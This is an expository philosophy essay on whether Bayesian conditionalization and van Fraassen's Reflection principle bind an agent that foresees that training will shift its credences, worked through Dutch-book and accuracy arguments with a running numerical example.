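# Is conditionalization rational for an agent that foresees its training will change its credences?

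## Credences, updating rules and a foreseen change of mind

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly an agent should believe things and how those strengths should change with evidence. Under its usual rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns something adopts the degrees of belief it already held on the supposition that this thing was true. The rule suits a person who adjusts their beliefs after reading a thermometer. It is much less clear how the rule applies to an agent that knows in advance that a drug, a persuader or its own training will change its mind, and philosophers have debated this since the 1980s.

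Philosophers have invented many agents in this position, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects several. In an example from David Christensen, someone is certain to take LSQ, a drug that makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. In one from Patrick Maher, someone is 90 percent sure that a magician friend, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed, and also knows that Persi is eloquent enough to remove the remaining doubt whether or not he deserves to be believed. Briggs adds an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they hold that people may choose what to believe), and who is 90 percent sure of becoming a theist after immersion there.

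Suppose an agent has a modest degree of belief in some proposition X, and knows that by next week a process outside its control will have made it far more confident of X. The general puzzle is what the agent should believe about X today, what it should plan today to believe next week, and what it should believe next week once it finds itself confident. With LSQ, the question about today seems easy, because taking a drug is no evidence that one can fly. It is harder when the process also responds to the facts about X, since the foreseen confidence may then be some evidence for X.

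### The basic quantities

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a test will produce a good or bad report about X, and the agent regards thirty possible cases as equally likely. The report is good in ten cases, and X is true in seven of those. The report is bad in the other twenty, and X is true in two of those. X is therefore true in nine of the thirty cases, so the agent's credence in X is 0.3.

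Credences are roughly connected to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a toy version of this connection, in which an agent with credence 0.3 in X may pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if X is true and nothing otherwise. Thirty dollars is the fair betting price because, in the agent's view, a 0.3 chance of gaining $70 balances a 0.7 chance of losing $30. The connection is only rough because people have other reasons for refusing bets. For example, someone who hates the anxiety of gambling might turn down a cheap ticket on a proposition they strongly believe.

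The other common way to assess a credence is by its distance from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score is the square of that distance, so a lower score is better. A credence of 0.3 in X scores 0.49 if X turns out true and 0.09 if X turns out false.

A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. It equals the agent's credence in both propositions together divided by its credence in the supposed one. The agent's credence in X given a good report is 7/30 divided by 10/30, which is 0.7. Given a bad report, it is 2/30 divided by 20/30, which is 0.1. "The report is good" and "the report is bad" form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true. The agent's present credence in X is therefore the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by its credence in each report.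 One third of 0.7 plus two thirds of 0.1 is 0.3.

With these in hand, conditionalization has an exact statement. If E is everything the agent has learned, then

new credence in X = old credence in X given E.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the procedure into steps. On a good report, the agent drops its credence in each of the twenty bad-report cases to zero. It then multiplies its credence in each of the ten remaining cases by the same factor, here three, so that these credences sum to 1. Its credence in X is then 0.7. The rule's intuitive appeal is that it preserves the ratio of seven to three among the good-report cases. A good report is equally compatible with all ten, so it gives no reason to favour some over others. The agent's credences before the change are its prior, and its credences afterwards are its posterior.

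Discussions of this principle often also involve Jeffrey's rule and Reflection. Jeffrey's rule, named for Richard Jeffrey, applies when experience shifts the agent's credences over a partition without making it certain of any member. The agent averages its old conditional credences, weighted by its new credences in the members of the partition. If it glimpses the report in bad light and becomes 75 percent confident that the report is good, its credence in X becomes 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.55. Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, requires the agent's present credence in X to be c on the supposition that its later credence in X will be c. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, which relates credences at two different times, Reflection constrains only what the agent believes now, including what it believes about its future self.

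### Where a change of credence starts

The encyclopedia's standard version of the norm says that credences ought to change "by and only by conditionalization" on new evidence. Otte (2006), in *A Problem with Bayesian Conditionalization*, points out that this can't be quite right. To conditionalize on E, an agent must already have become certain of E, and something must have made it certain, ordinarily an experience. So Bayesians have to allow that a belief may rationally change as the direct result of experience, and to distinguish this from a belief changing because another belief has changed.

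Otte's example of a rock climber named Al shows the difference. Al looks at a piton in a crack and becomes certain that it is rusty, without calculating this from his earlier credences. Before he looked, his credence that the piton would hold a fall, given that it was rusty, was 0.7. If his new belief about the rust is the only thing bearing on his trust in the piton, conditionalization sets his new credence that it would hold at 0.7. The rule constrains that credence but not his belief about the rust. Otte summarizes the Bayesian position on changes that come directly from experience as "everything is permitted". Jeffrey's rule has the same limit, because it takes the new weights on the partition as given and governs only what follows from them.

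A change caused by a drug or a training run doesn't fit easily into either of Otte's categories, direct changes in belief and changes that come from other beliefs. Taking LSQ doesn't put anyone in touch with a fact about flying, the way looking at a piton puts Al in touch with the piton. In Christensen's story, the drug doesn't work through the person's other beliefs either. Otte allows for rational changes that come from neither experience nor other beliefs, with memory and a priori belief as possible examples, but LSQ is hardly a case of those. If we count its effect as a direct change anyway, conditionalization doesn't rule out the new belief about flying and constrains only the beliefs that follow from it.

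In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla argues that most statements of the rule give wrong answers because they leave out what caused the new credences. Suppose an observer is about to look at a vase in dim light, with credence 1/4 that it is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. A fair coin has also landed out of sight. The observer looks, becomes certain that the vase is either blue or green, and becomes 99 percent confident that it is green. Conditionalizing on "blue or green", the strongest proposition of which the observer has become certain, would give green a credence of 1/2, despite the observer's 99 percent confidence. It would give "green, and the coin landed heads" a credence of 1/4. Jeffrey's rule gives the latter 99/200, which is obviously much closer to the right answer.

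Rescorla argues that the glance also moved credence directly from blue to green, so the new certainty was not the only source of the change. He therefore adds a condition about causes. An agent should conditionalize on a member of a partition when it becomes certain of that member and its new credences over the partition *mediate* the whole transition. Roughly, this means that whatever happened to the agent affected its other credences only through its credences over the partition, and that nothing else interfered with them. A version for Jeffrey's rule keeps the condition about causes but doesn't require certainty.

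Such a transition can start with perception or testimony, but also with a bump on the head that convinces someone that they are an architect, or a pill with the same effect. The bump and the pill cause non-evidential shifts, which are changes of credence that are not responses to evidence. Rescorla deliberately keeps words like "learning" and "evidence" out of the norm so that it can cover these shifts. Someone whom a pill has made certain of E has not learned E, but there is still a right and a wrong way to adjust their other credences.

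The condition about causes matters a good deal for an agent in training. Suppose the agent reads a good report, and its certainty about the report is the only thing that moves its other credences. Rescorla's norm then requires it to end with credence 0.7 in X. Now suppose training also pushes its credence in X upward directly, and it ends at 0.9. The agent's certainty about the report did not mediate the whole transition, so the norm does not apply, and the agent has not violated conditionalization in Rescorla's sense. The norm does not settle whether 0.9 is a reasonable credence.

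### Plan, forecast, change and state

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, begins by noting that the norm has several competing formulations, and asks which arguments support which. One difficulty is that "updating by conditionalization" can describe something an agent intends, something it expects of itself, something that happens to it, or the state it ends up in. These tend to coincide when only evidence changes an agent's credences, but they diverge when the agent foresees that training will change them too.

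An update plan is a rule, adopted in advance, that pairs each thing an agent might learn with the credences to adopt in response. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, gives the example of a parent choosing a child's pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. The plan is to believe that the pet is green on learning that it is a lizard, and to be 50 percent confident of red and 50 percent confident of spotted on learning that it is a salamander, with nothing else to go on. An agent can have such a plan today whatever happens tomorrow. According to Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, two of the most influential arguments for conditionalization, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's accuracy argument and David Lewis's betting argument, are both about plans. If so, they bear on what the agent should intend, and they need a further premise, such as a duty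 to carry out one's plans, to establish what it should believe next week.

The agent's forecast is its prediction of how its credences will in fact change. People often make plans that they predict they won't keep. Horowitz borrows an example from Miriam Schoenfield in which someone plans to leave at 10, knowing that this plan will get them out of the door at 10:30. Similarly, an agent can consistently plan to move to 0.7 on a good report and predict that it will move to 0.9. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that critics of Reflection mostly told stories like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would be dysfunctional while he heard the sirens. Ulysses's forecast was sound, and because of it he had his crew tie him to the mast.

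Horowitz also distinguishes a plan from a disposition, which is a tendency to respond to evidence in a certain way, whether or not the agent has planned anything. The difference matters for an agent facing training, because training could change its disposition before the report arrives without changing today's plan.

Rescorla's norm assesses the change in credences itself, as an event with causes. Someone may begin with sensible credences and then, after a bump on the head, become certain of something wildly implausible. Rescorla claims only that if the new certainty drives the whole transition and the person's other credences fail to follow it, something has gone wrong in the process, not that the person ought to conditionalize on the new certainty.

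The state after the change is the set of credences the agent then has. On Rescorla's account, a defect in the process does not show that the resulting credences are defective. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of judging the process by the credences it produced. An agent could reach a credence of 0.7 in X by reading a good report or by being hypnotized, and the credence would be the same.

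### Four trainings

A running example illustrates these distinctions. The agent's prior in X is 0.3. As above, the test report is good with probability 1/3, in which case X has probability 0.7, and bad with probability 2/3, in which case X has probability 0.1. The agent is about to go through one of four trainings. It knows which one and knows all the numbers, but it has no control over the process.

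| Training | Credence in X afterwards | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.7 after a good report, 0.1 after a bad one | The report |
| Fixed | 0.9 | The training alone, whatever the report |
| Slanted | 0.9 after a good report, 0.4 after a bad one | The report, with an upward push |
| Random | 0.7 with probability 1/3, 0.1 with probability 2/3 | A lottery unrelated to X |

Informative training gives the agent the same credence that conditionalizing on the report would. Fixed training is like a smaller dose of LSQ, because the agent can say today what its later credence will be, and that credence will not depend on the report. In all four trainings the agent could adopt the same update plan, which is to have a credence of 0.7 after a good report and 0.1 after a bad one. The informative case is the only one in which the agent predicts that its credence will always match the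 plan.

Slanted training leaves the agent's credence too high by the standard of that plan, by 0.2 after a good report and by 0.3 after a bad one. But the credence still depends on the report. If the agent remembers the set-up, it can work out that the report was good if its credence is now 0.9 and bad if it is 0.4.

Random training has the same two possible results as informative training, with the same probabilities, so an agent that forecast only its possible later credences and the chance of each would make the same forecast for both. The two kinds of training differ in how those credences relate to X. The agent's prior probability for X, conditional on training leaving it at 0.7, is 0.7 if the training is informative but still 0.3 if it is random.

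## The view that one should always plan to conditionalize

An agent that foresees that slanted training will give it credences of 0.9 and 0.4 can still plan to conditionalize and adopt 0.7 and 0.1. Defenders of conditionalization can say that it should do so, and that the forecast is irrelevant to what it should plan. A bookkeeper who knows that they get one sum in a hundred wrong has no reason to plan to get any wrong, and when they do make a mistake, the fault is in how they carried out the plan rather than in the plan itself.

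Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, carefully states the norm behind this view. Conditionalization governs an agent's plans or dispositions for updating, not how its credences in fact change, at least not directly. Someone who is about to feel the effects of LSQ can therefore satisfy the norm perfectly, even though their confidence about flying will depart from their plan once the drug works. On this view, that departure is a failure to carry out a good plan, and it gives them no reason to have planned on believing that they can fly.

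Pettigrew counts at least four arguments for the norm. Two concern what an agent could gain or lose by acting on its credences, and two concern the accuracy of those credences.

### The Lewis–Teller Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out, although the agent regards each bet as fair when accepting it. David Lewis devised one against agents that plan to update in a way other than conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

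Take an agent that plans to move to 0.9 on a good report, although its credence in X given a good report is 0.7. A bookmaker knows the agent's credences and its plan, but knows no more than the agent does about X or the report. The bookmaker offers three bets:

1. Before the report, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for $0.70. The ticket pays $1 if X is true, but it is void unless the report is good, in which case the agent keeps the money. If the report is bad, the agent gives the $0.70 back.
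2. Also before the report, the agent buys a side bet that pays $0.20 if the report is good. Its credence in a good report is 1/3, so the fair price is a third of $0.20, or about $0.067.
3. If the report is good, the agent buys a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. Its credence in X is now 0.9, so it pays $0.90.

The price in the first bet is fair because the agent could make the same deal from two ordinary bets. It could sell one ticket that pays $1 if the report is good and X is true, at a fair price of 7/30 of a dollar, and another that pays $0.70 if the report is bad, at a fair price of two thirds of $0.70. The two prices add up to $0.70, which the agent refunds if the report is bad.

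The agent's gains and losses, in dollars, are as follows.

| Bet | Good report, X true | Good report, X false | Bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional ticket at 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Buys the side bet at 0.067 | +0.133 | +0.133 | −0.067 |
| Buys a ticket on X at 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | no bet |
| Total | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.067 |

On a good report the agent has sold a ticket for $0.70 and bought an identical one for $0.90, so it is down $0.20 whether or not X is true. The side bet spreads this loss so that the agent also loses if the report is bad. In general, the guaranteed loss is the gap between the planned credence and the conditional credence, multiplied by the credence in the evidence. If the planned credence is too low, the bookmaker reverses the bets. A second book of the same kind exploits the other half of the slanted plan, moving to 0.4 on a bad report. There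 the gap is 0.3 and the credence in a bad report is 2/3, so the guaranteed loss is $0.20.

An agent that plans to conditionalize sells and buys at the same price, $0.70, so it loses nothing to this particular book, and no other book can guarantee it a loss. The agent expects X to be true in seven out of ten good-report cases, so a ticket on X that it will buy for $0.70 after a good report has an expected value of zero by its present credences. The same is true of every other bet that a conditionalizer will later regard as fair. A package of such bets therefore also has an expected value of zero, whereas a package that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. For the agent that will pay $0.90, the later ticket has an expected value today of minus $0.067, which is exactly the amount that the bookmaker extracts.

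### Expected accuracy

Even someone who accepts this argument might wonder what money has to do with belief. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) start instead from the idea that an updating rule is epistemically rational if and only if one can reasonably expect it to lead to epistemically good outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

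*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs 2018) presents a version in which the agent has a prior and will learn one proposition from a partition. To score a plan in a possible case, one finds the proposition the agent would learn in that case and measures the inaccuracy of the credences that the plan prescribes in response. The plan's expected inaccuracy is the average of these scores, weighted by the agent's present credences in the cases.

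The important assumption is that the measure of inaccuracy is *strictly proper*. This means that an agent with probabilistic credences always expects its own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. The Brier score has this property, and a little algebra shows why. If X has probability p in the agent's view, the expected Brier score of a credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

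The first term on the right doesn't depend on x, and the second is a penalty for departing from p. The penalty is zero only when x equals p.

For the running example, p is 0.7 among the good-report cases and 0.1 among the bad-report cases. The expected scores for the two plans are therefore:

| Report | Credence in the report | Plan of 0.7 and 0.1 | Plan of 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
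| Bad | 2/3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | | 0.13 | about 0.203 |

The informative plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.13 because the report leaves some uncertainty about X. Every other plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.13 plus a penalty for departing from the conditional credences. For the slanted plan, the penalty is a third of 0.2² plus two thirds of 0.3², or about 0.073. If an agent with these credences ought to minimize expected inaccuracy, it ought to plan to adopt the credences 0.7 and 0.1.

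Pettigrew and Briggs credit Peter M. Brown (1976) with an older, less well-known practical version of this argument. Brown scores a plan by the choices it would lead the agent to make. Suppose that after the report someone will offer the agent a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if X is true. Under the slanted plan the agent buys the ticket after a good report, and by its present credences it expects to lose ten cents whenever it does, while under the conditionalizing plan it declines. Brown shows that planning to conditionalize maximizes expected utility whatever options the agent will face, and that for any other plan there is some set of options on which the agent expects conditionalizing to do strictly better.

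Some decision theorists, however, reject expected-value reasoning even as a norm for ordinary choices, because it rules out certain kinds of aversion to risk. Pettigrew and Briggs also ask why the agent's present credences should determine which plan is best. The evidence may uniquely support those credences, but then the argument applies only to agents who have them. Or perhaps it is simply foolish to choose an option that one expects to do worse. This is reasonable, but a foolish choice isn't necessarily inconsistent, and it can turn out well, as when someone wins the lottery.

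### Accuracy dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs therefore offer an argument that doesn't rely on expectations. They score a prior and a plan as a pair, by adding the inaccuracy of the prior to the inaccuracy of the credences the plan prescribes given what the agent learns. (A weighted sum works too, so the agent may care less about its future accuracy than about its present accuracy.) They prove, among other things, that whenever the plan is not to conditionalize on the prior, the pair is *accuracy-dominated*, meaning that some other pair is less inaccurate in every possible case. This better pair consists of a probabilistic prior and a plan to conditionalize on it.

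For an example of such a pair, take again the agent that plans to have credence 0.9 in X after a good report, and suppose that it conditionalizes after a bad one. Its prior is 7/30 for "good report and X", 3/30 for "good report and not X" and 20/30 for "bad report". An alternative agent has 0.26, 0.06 and 0.68 for the same three propositions. Its credence in X given a good report is 0.26 divided by 0.32, or 0.8125, and it plans to have that credence after a good report. Both agents have credence 0.1 in X after a bad report, so we can leave out the score for that credence. The following totals are the sums of the Brier scores for the three prior credences and the later credence in X after a good report.

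| What happens | Original prior and plan | Alternative prior and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good report, X true | 1.052 | 1.049 |
| Good report, X false | 2.119 | 2.074 |
| Bad report | 0.176 | 0.174 |

All three rows show an improvement, though it is tiny in two of them. The original agent can therefore see that it could have done better without knowing anything about X or trusting any particular credences. The dominance argument adds this to Greaves and Wallace's argument, and it makes violating conditionalization look like a form of inconsistency, similar to having preferences that guarantee a loss of money, and not merely like a poor gamble.

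The example also shows a limit of the dominance argument. The alternative agent lowers its planned credence from 0.9, but not all the way to 0.7, and raises its prior to match. Dominance counts against combining the original prior with the original plan, but it does not settle which of the two should change. Philosophers say that such a norm has *wide scope*. The expected-accuracy argument has narrow scope, because it takes the prior as given and derives from it what the agent should plan.

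The difference is serious for an agent facing training. Suppose the agent is convinced that its credence in X will be 0.9 after a good report. It could remove the inconsistency by raising today's conditional credence in X, given a good report, to 0.9. But nothing about the report supports doing that. Pettigrew and Briggs, following Susan Vineberg, acknowledge the general problem: a flawed agent that can't help holding an unreasonable attitude may have to choose between being consistent with it and keeping its other attitudes reasonable. They accept that it may then be rational to be inconsistent. So the dominance argument does not show that an agent stuck with a foreseen 0.9 should bring today's credences into line with it.

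Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, corrects one part of the theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had also claimed that no pair consisting of a probabilistic prior and a conditionalizing plan is ever dominated, even weakly. In Nielsen's counterexample, an agent has credence zero in something it might learn. Its credences conditional on that evidence are undefined, so any plan for responding to it counts as conditionalizing, including a plan to become certain of something that the evidence rules out. A sensible plan is more accurate if the agent gets that evidence and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen shows that a slightly weaker claim is true and gives a simpler proof that every non-conditionalizing pair is dominated. The agent in the running example gives both reports positive credence, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it.

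### An agent that may not carry out its plan

All four arguments assume that an agent can choose a plan and will then follow it, and both assumptions are problematic for an agent under training.

An agent can choose its intentions, but it usually can't choose its dispositions. Pettigrew uses "plan" to cover both, and Pettigrew and Briggs describe the failing that their argument exposes as an inconsistency between a person's credences and their dispositions to change their mind. If training has already disposed the agent to respond to a good report with a credence of 0.9, it has this flaw now, even if it sincerely intends to respond with 0.7. If the training is still to come, its present disposition may be fine. A defender who claims that a foreseen distortion leaves the agent blameless today should therefore say whether they mean its intentions or its dispositions. The defence works best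 for intentions and for dispositions that training hasn't yet changed.

Greaves and Wallace's method scores a plan by the credences it assigns, as if the agent were certain to adopt them. Under slanted training, an agent that plans on 0.7 and 0.1 will in fact have 0.9 and 0.4, so it can expect a score of about 0.203 from making the plan, not the 0.13 that the method gives.

The gap can even make another plan look better. Suppose training adds 0.2 to the credence the agent would otherwise have adopted after a good report, and 0.3 after a bad one. If the agent plans on 0.5 and 0, it will end up at 0.7 and 0.3. Its expected Brier score is then about 0.157, well below the 0.203 it would expect from planning to conditionalize. So conditionalizing is not the most useful plan for the agent to make here.

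The defender can reply that this agent aims at 0.5 because it wants to end near 0.7, much as people set a clock ten minutes fast to be on time. The agent still thinks a good report supports a probability of 0.7 for X, and the arguments are about that opinion. I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows the view to a claim about which credences the agent should regard as the right response to each report. The agent might still have practical reasons to aim for different credences.

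Pettigrew and Briggs consider two ways to get from a good plan to a conclusion about what the agent should believe after the report. One uses a principle from Sarah Paul, *diachronic continence*, which says it is irrational to abandon a plan, at least when nothing has happened in the meantime that one hadn't allowed for. An agent that knew every detail of its training in advance did allow for it, so this condition is met. But the agent didn't choose to abandon its plan, because the training changed its credences. Unless the principle covers only changes that are up to the agent, it has the odd implication that the agent is irrational because of what its trainers did.

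The other way is to evaluate the new credences by the old ones. Pettigrew and Briggs doubt that the old credences have the authority for this, because they are out of date after the report. One repair is to keep the old credences but count only the cases that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that conditionalizing then minimizes expected inaccuracy. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument that Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew first proposed in 2010, and its corresponding premise is called *Maximize Evidentially-Truncated Subjective Expected Utility*. In the running example, an agent with a good report would consider only the ten good-report cases. By its old credences, 0.7 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.21 in those cases, against 0.25 for 0.9.

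For an agent that training has already moved to 0.9, however, the expected score is 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.13 for 0.7. Strict propriety guarantees that any probabilistic credences have the best expected score when evaluated by those same credences. The accuracy arguments therefore can't settle which credences are better without a reason to prefer the old ones to the new ones. The agent may well have such a reason if it remembers how the training worked, but the reason would come from facts about the training rather than from the theorem.

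### What the agent learns

The arguments also assume that the agent will learn only which member of a partition is true, and that it knows the partition in advance. A test report fits this assumption well, but training often won't, because the agent may learn other things along with the report, or may be unable to tell a report from a change to its credences that isn't based on evidence. Nielsen keeps the assumption for the sake of the mathematics but grants that it is "not really philosophically defensible".

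Another assumption, which Rescorla noticed and Pettigrew takes up, is that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Training could easily violate this assumption by leaving the agent certain that the report was good when it was bad. The Lewis–Teller book then no longer guarantees a loss. The conditional ticket is void and the agent loses $0.067 on the side bet, but it also buys a ticket on X for $0.90. If X is true, the agent makes $0.10 on that ticket and ends about $0.03 ahead.

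Rescorla's improved Dutch book closes the gap by using later bets that the agent will accept no matter what it has become certain of. In the running example, the bookmaker can make the last ticket void unless the report was good, and offer it for $0.90 in every case. An agent certain that the report was good regards this as an ordinary ticket on X at a fair price, while one certain that it was bad expects the ticket to be void and so doesn't object to the price. The agent again loses $0.067 in every case, even when it is wrong about the report. The argument for planning to conditionalize therefore still holds even when training might make the agent certain of something false.

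### Planning a distortion and predicting one

A plan to use slanted updating fails every test above. It is less clear that the arguments apply to an agent that plans to have a credence of 0.7, predicts that its credence will be 0.9 and can't do anything about it.

The accuracy arguments have little bearing on this agent, because they compare options and the agent has not chosen 0.9. The Dutch book is more awkward, because an agent that will pay $0.90 for the ticket loses the same $0.067 whether it planned to pay that price or only foresaw that it would. The two cases differ in where the fault lies, but whether there is any fault depends on whether a foreseeable loss is a sign of irrationality.

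Pettigrew and Briggs give an example that suggests caution. Someone buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes their mind in the afternoon, and sells the tickets to a friend for slightly less than they paid. The buyer would have had more money if they had done neither, but each choice seemed best to them when they made it, and there is nothing irrational about changing one's mind. Pettigrew and Briggs conclude that their argument doesn't establish the familiar form of conditionalization, on which an agent that had a given prior and then learned E must adopt its old credences conditional on E. They do think the argument establishes that the earlier and later credences ought to fit together.

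Pettigrew later treats Christensen's drug, which makes a person confident that they can fly, in the same way. The person's disbelief today and their later belief are jointly irrational, but only because the later belief is irrational, and the person is not at fault for today's disbelief. Maher argues in *Diachronic Rationality* that rationality does not require Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to *implement* a change of credence that violates it. An agent may be implementing such a change if it signs up for slanted training, but not if it is merely scheduled for it.

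It is harder to call every foreseen departure from conditionalization a failure when the later credence is reasonable. Pettigrew imagines someone whose evidence permits either of two sets of credences. In the evening, after a stressful day, they favour the more extreme set. They know that after a night's sleep, with no new evidence, they will favour the other. If one should always plan to conditionalize, they should plan to wake up with their evening credences. Pettigrew is unsure whether the overnight change is irrational, and it is hard to see it as a malfunction like the effect of LSQ.

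### Two dissents

In *Against Conditionalization* (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos reject the rule as a general requirement and deny that Dutch books can support it. They argue that an agent needs only ordinary deductive logic, not a special rule about updating, to see that a package of bets is bound to lose, and that it can turn the package down for that reason alone, whatever its credences are.

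The agent that plans on 0.9 can indeed avoid the loss by refusing to sell the conditional ticket for $0.70. But it would then be refusing a price that is fair by its own credences, and it would still value the ticket at $0.70 on the supposition of a good report while planning to value it at $0.90 once the report arrived. A defender can say that the real complaint is this mismatch, which the bookmaker only exposed. The objection also doesn't affect the accuracy arguments, since an agent can't avoid having inaccurate credences by declining bets.

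Van Fraassen's dissent is more sympathetic to the rule. In *Conditionalization, A New Argument For* (1999), he argues that conditionalizing is correct under special conditions, which hold in scientific experiments, for example, but are far from universal. He starts from the premise that an agent's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences it might have later. Pettigrew sets out how conditionalization follows, and the running example is enough to show the steps.

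Suppose the agent will become certain either that the report is good or that it is bad, and let w be the weight on its possible credences after a good report. Its present credence in a good report is 1/3. Later that credence will be either 1 or 0, so the weighted average is w, and w must be 1/3. Now consider the proposition that the report is good and X is true, in which the agent's present credence is 7/30. After a bad report, its credence in this proposition will be 0. After a good report, that credence will equal its credence in X, since the agent will be certain that the report is good. So a third of its credence in X after a good report must equal 7/30, and that credence must be 0.7.

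The derivation uses neither bets nor a measure of accuracy. It assumes that the agent will become certain of exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive propositions, but not that this proposition is true. If training changes the agent's credences without making it certain of anything, the averaging requirement may still apply, but conditionalization no longer follows from it.

It is also not enough for the agent's later credence in X alone to average out to its current credence. Random training meets that condition, although the lottery gives the agent no information about X. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) impose the much stronger condition that the later beliefs average out given every event the agent might learn of, not just overall. They prove that only one set of later beliefs meets this condition, apart from differences that have probability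 zero. For an agent that conditionalizes on events, that set is the one conditionalization yields. As they point out, the proof assumes Bayesian updating on events, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that they should update that way.

Slanted training violates van Fraassen's requirement even for X alone, because no weighted average of 0.9 and 0.4 is as low as 0.3. Someone who thinks rationality governs only plans will attribute this failure to the training and see no reason to change the agent's prior. Van Fraassen's starting point challenges that answer, since it concerns the credences the agent expects to have, whether or not it planned to have them.

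## The view that present credences must fit foreseen ones

Van Fraassen's demand that present credences fit foreseen ones comes from Reflection, a principle he set out in *Belief and the Will* (1984). If an agent gives positive probability to later having credence c in X, then its present credence in X, conditional on having that later credence, should be c. In effect, the agent must treat its future self the way people treat a weather forecaster they trust. If they learned today that tomorrow's forecast would give a 70 percent chance of rain, they would immediately become 70 percent confident of rain.

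The statistician Michael Goldstein had published a principle equivalent to Reflection in 1983, as van Fraassen acknowledged in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Goldstein's principle requires one's estimate of a quantity today to equal the estimate one expects, on average, to make later. A credence in X is an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, so for X alone the principle requires only that the present credence equal the probability-weighted average of the foreseen ones (the averaging condition). The principle is as strong as Reflection only because it covers every quantity, including those that depend on the agent's later credence.

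The 1995 paper replaces Reflection with a General Reflection Principle that seems weaker. It requires one's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions one might come to have. The four trainings fare as follows.

| Training | Is 0.3 within the foreseen range? | Is 0.3 the foreseen average? | Does Reflection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Yes, 0.1 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed | No, only 0.9 | No, 0.9 | No |
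| Slanted | No, 0.4 to 0.9 | No, about 0.57 | No |
| Random | Yes, 0.1 to 0.7 | Yes | No |

Van Fraassen applies General Reflection to estimates of all quantities, and he shows that the 1984 principle then follows for an agent that has exact credences and always knows its current credences. For such an agent, the weaker principle is therefore no more permissive about random training than the 1984 principle, though it seems to be. His proof uses a quantity that one can think of as a contract. The contract is void unless the agent's later credence in X is 0.7. If it is 0.7, the contract pays $0.30 if X is true and costs $0.70 if X is false.

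After random training the agent will value this contract at zero, whatever happened in the lottery. If its credence in X is then 0.7, the possible gain and loss balance, and if it is 0.1, the contract is void. The range of its foreseen estimates therefore contains only zero, so General Reflection requires it to value the contract at zero today. But today it thinks the lottery has nothing to do with X, so it values the contract at a third of (0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.70), or about minus $0.133. The two principles really differ only for people with vague opinions, such as someone who thinks rain is between two and three times as likely as not.

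### Belief as a promise

Van Fraassen uses a view he calls voluntarism to explain why a person's present opinions should fit their future ones. On this view, stating a credence is making a commitment, much like making a promise, rather than reporting a fact about one's psychology.

Van Fraassen illustrates the difference with a marriage proposal. Asked "Will you marry me?", a woman answers that she fully intends to, and that statistics show such intentions lead to marriage in 78 percent of cases. She may be sincere and her statistics may be right, but she is speaking as a bystander to the decision rather than as the person making it. Van Fraassen thinks an agent takes the same attitude to its own judgment when it says "X is 30 percent likely, and next week I will think it 90 percent likely for no good reason."

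Van Fraassen connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will rain" could easily be true of someone, but nobody can coherently believe it of themselves. The fault is in the state of opinion, not the proposition. He models incoherence on this case and sees violations of Reflection as the same fault spread over time.

Extending Moore's paradox over time looks doubtful. Someone can sensibly believe "I can't fly, and after I take LSQ I will believe that I can." This sounds like Moore's sentence only if the speaker also vouches for the later belief, as people vouch for what they believe now. So the comparison with Moore depends on the comparison with promising, and people don't normally make promises about processes they don't control.

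### The bets

In 1984 van Fraassen also argued for Reflection with a Dutch book. In the simplest case, fixed training will raise the agent's credence in X from 0.3 to 0.9 by next week. The agent now sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, for $0.30, and next week buys it back for $0.90. Each price is fair by the agent's credence at the time, but it loses $0.60 whether or not X is true.

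That trade won't work against random training, because the bookmaker can't tell whether the agent will later price the ticket above or below $0.30. A conditional bet avoids this problem. The agent's credence in X, given that training leaves it at 0.7, is still 0.3, so it will sell for $0.30 a ticket that is void unless training leaves it at 0.7. It will also pay about $0.133 for a side bet that pays $0.40 if training leaves it at 0.7, since it thinks this has a one-third chance of happening. If it does happen, the agent buys the ticket back for $0.70. It loses $0.40 on the ticket and wins $0.40 on the side bet, so it is down the $0.133 it paid for the side bet. If training leaves it at 0.1 instead, the ticket is void, the side bet pays nothing, and the agent is down the same $0.133.

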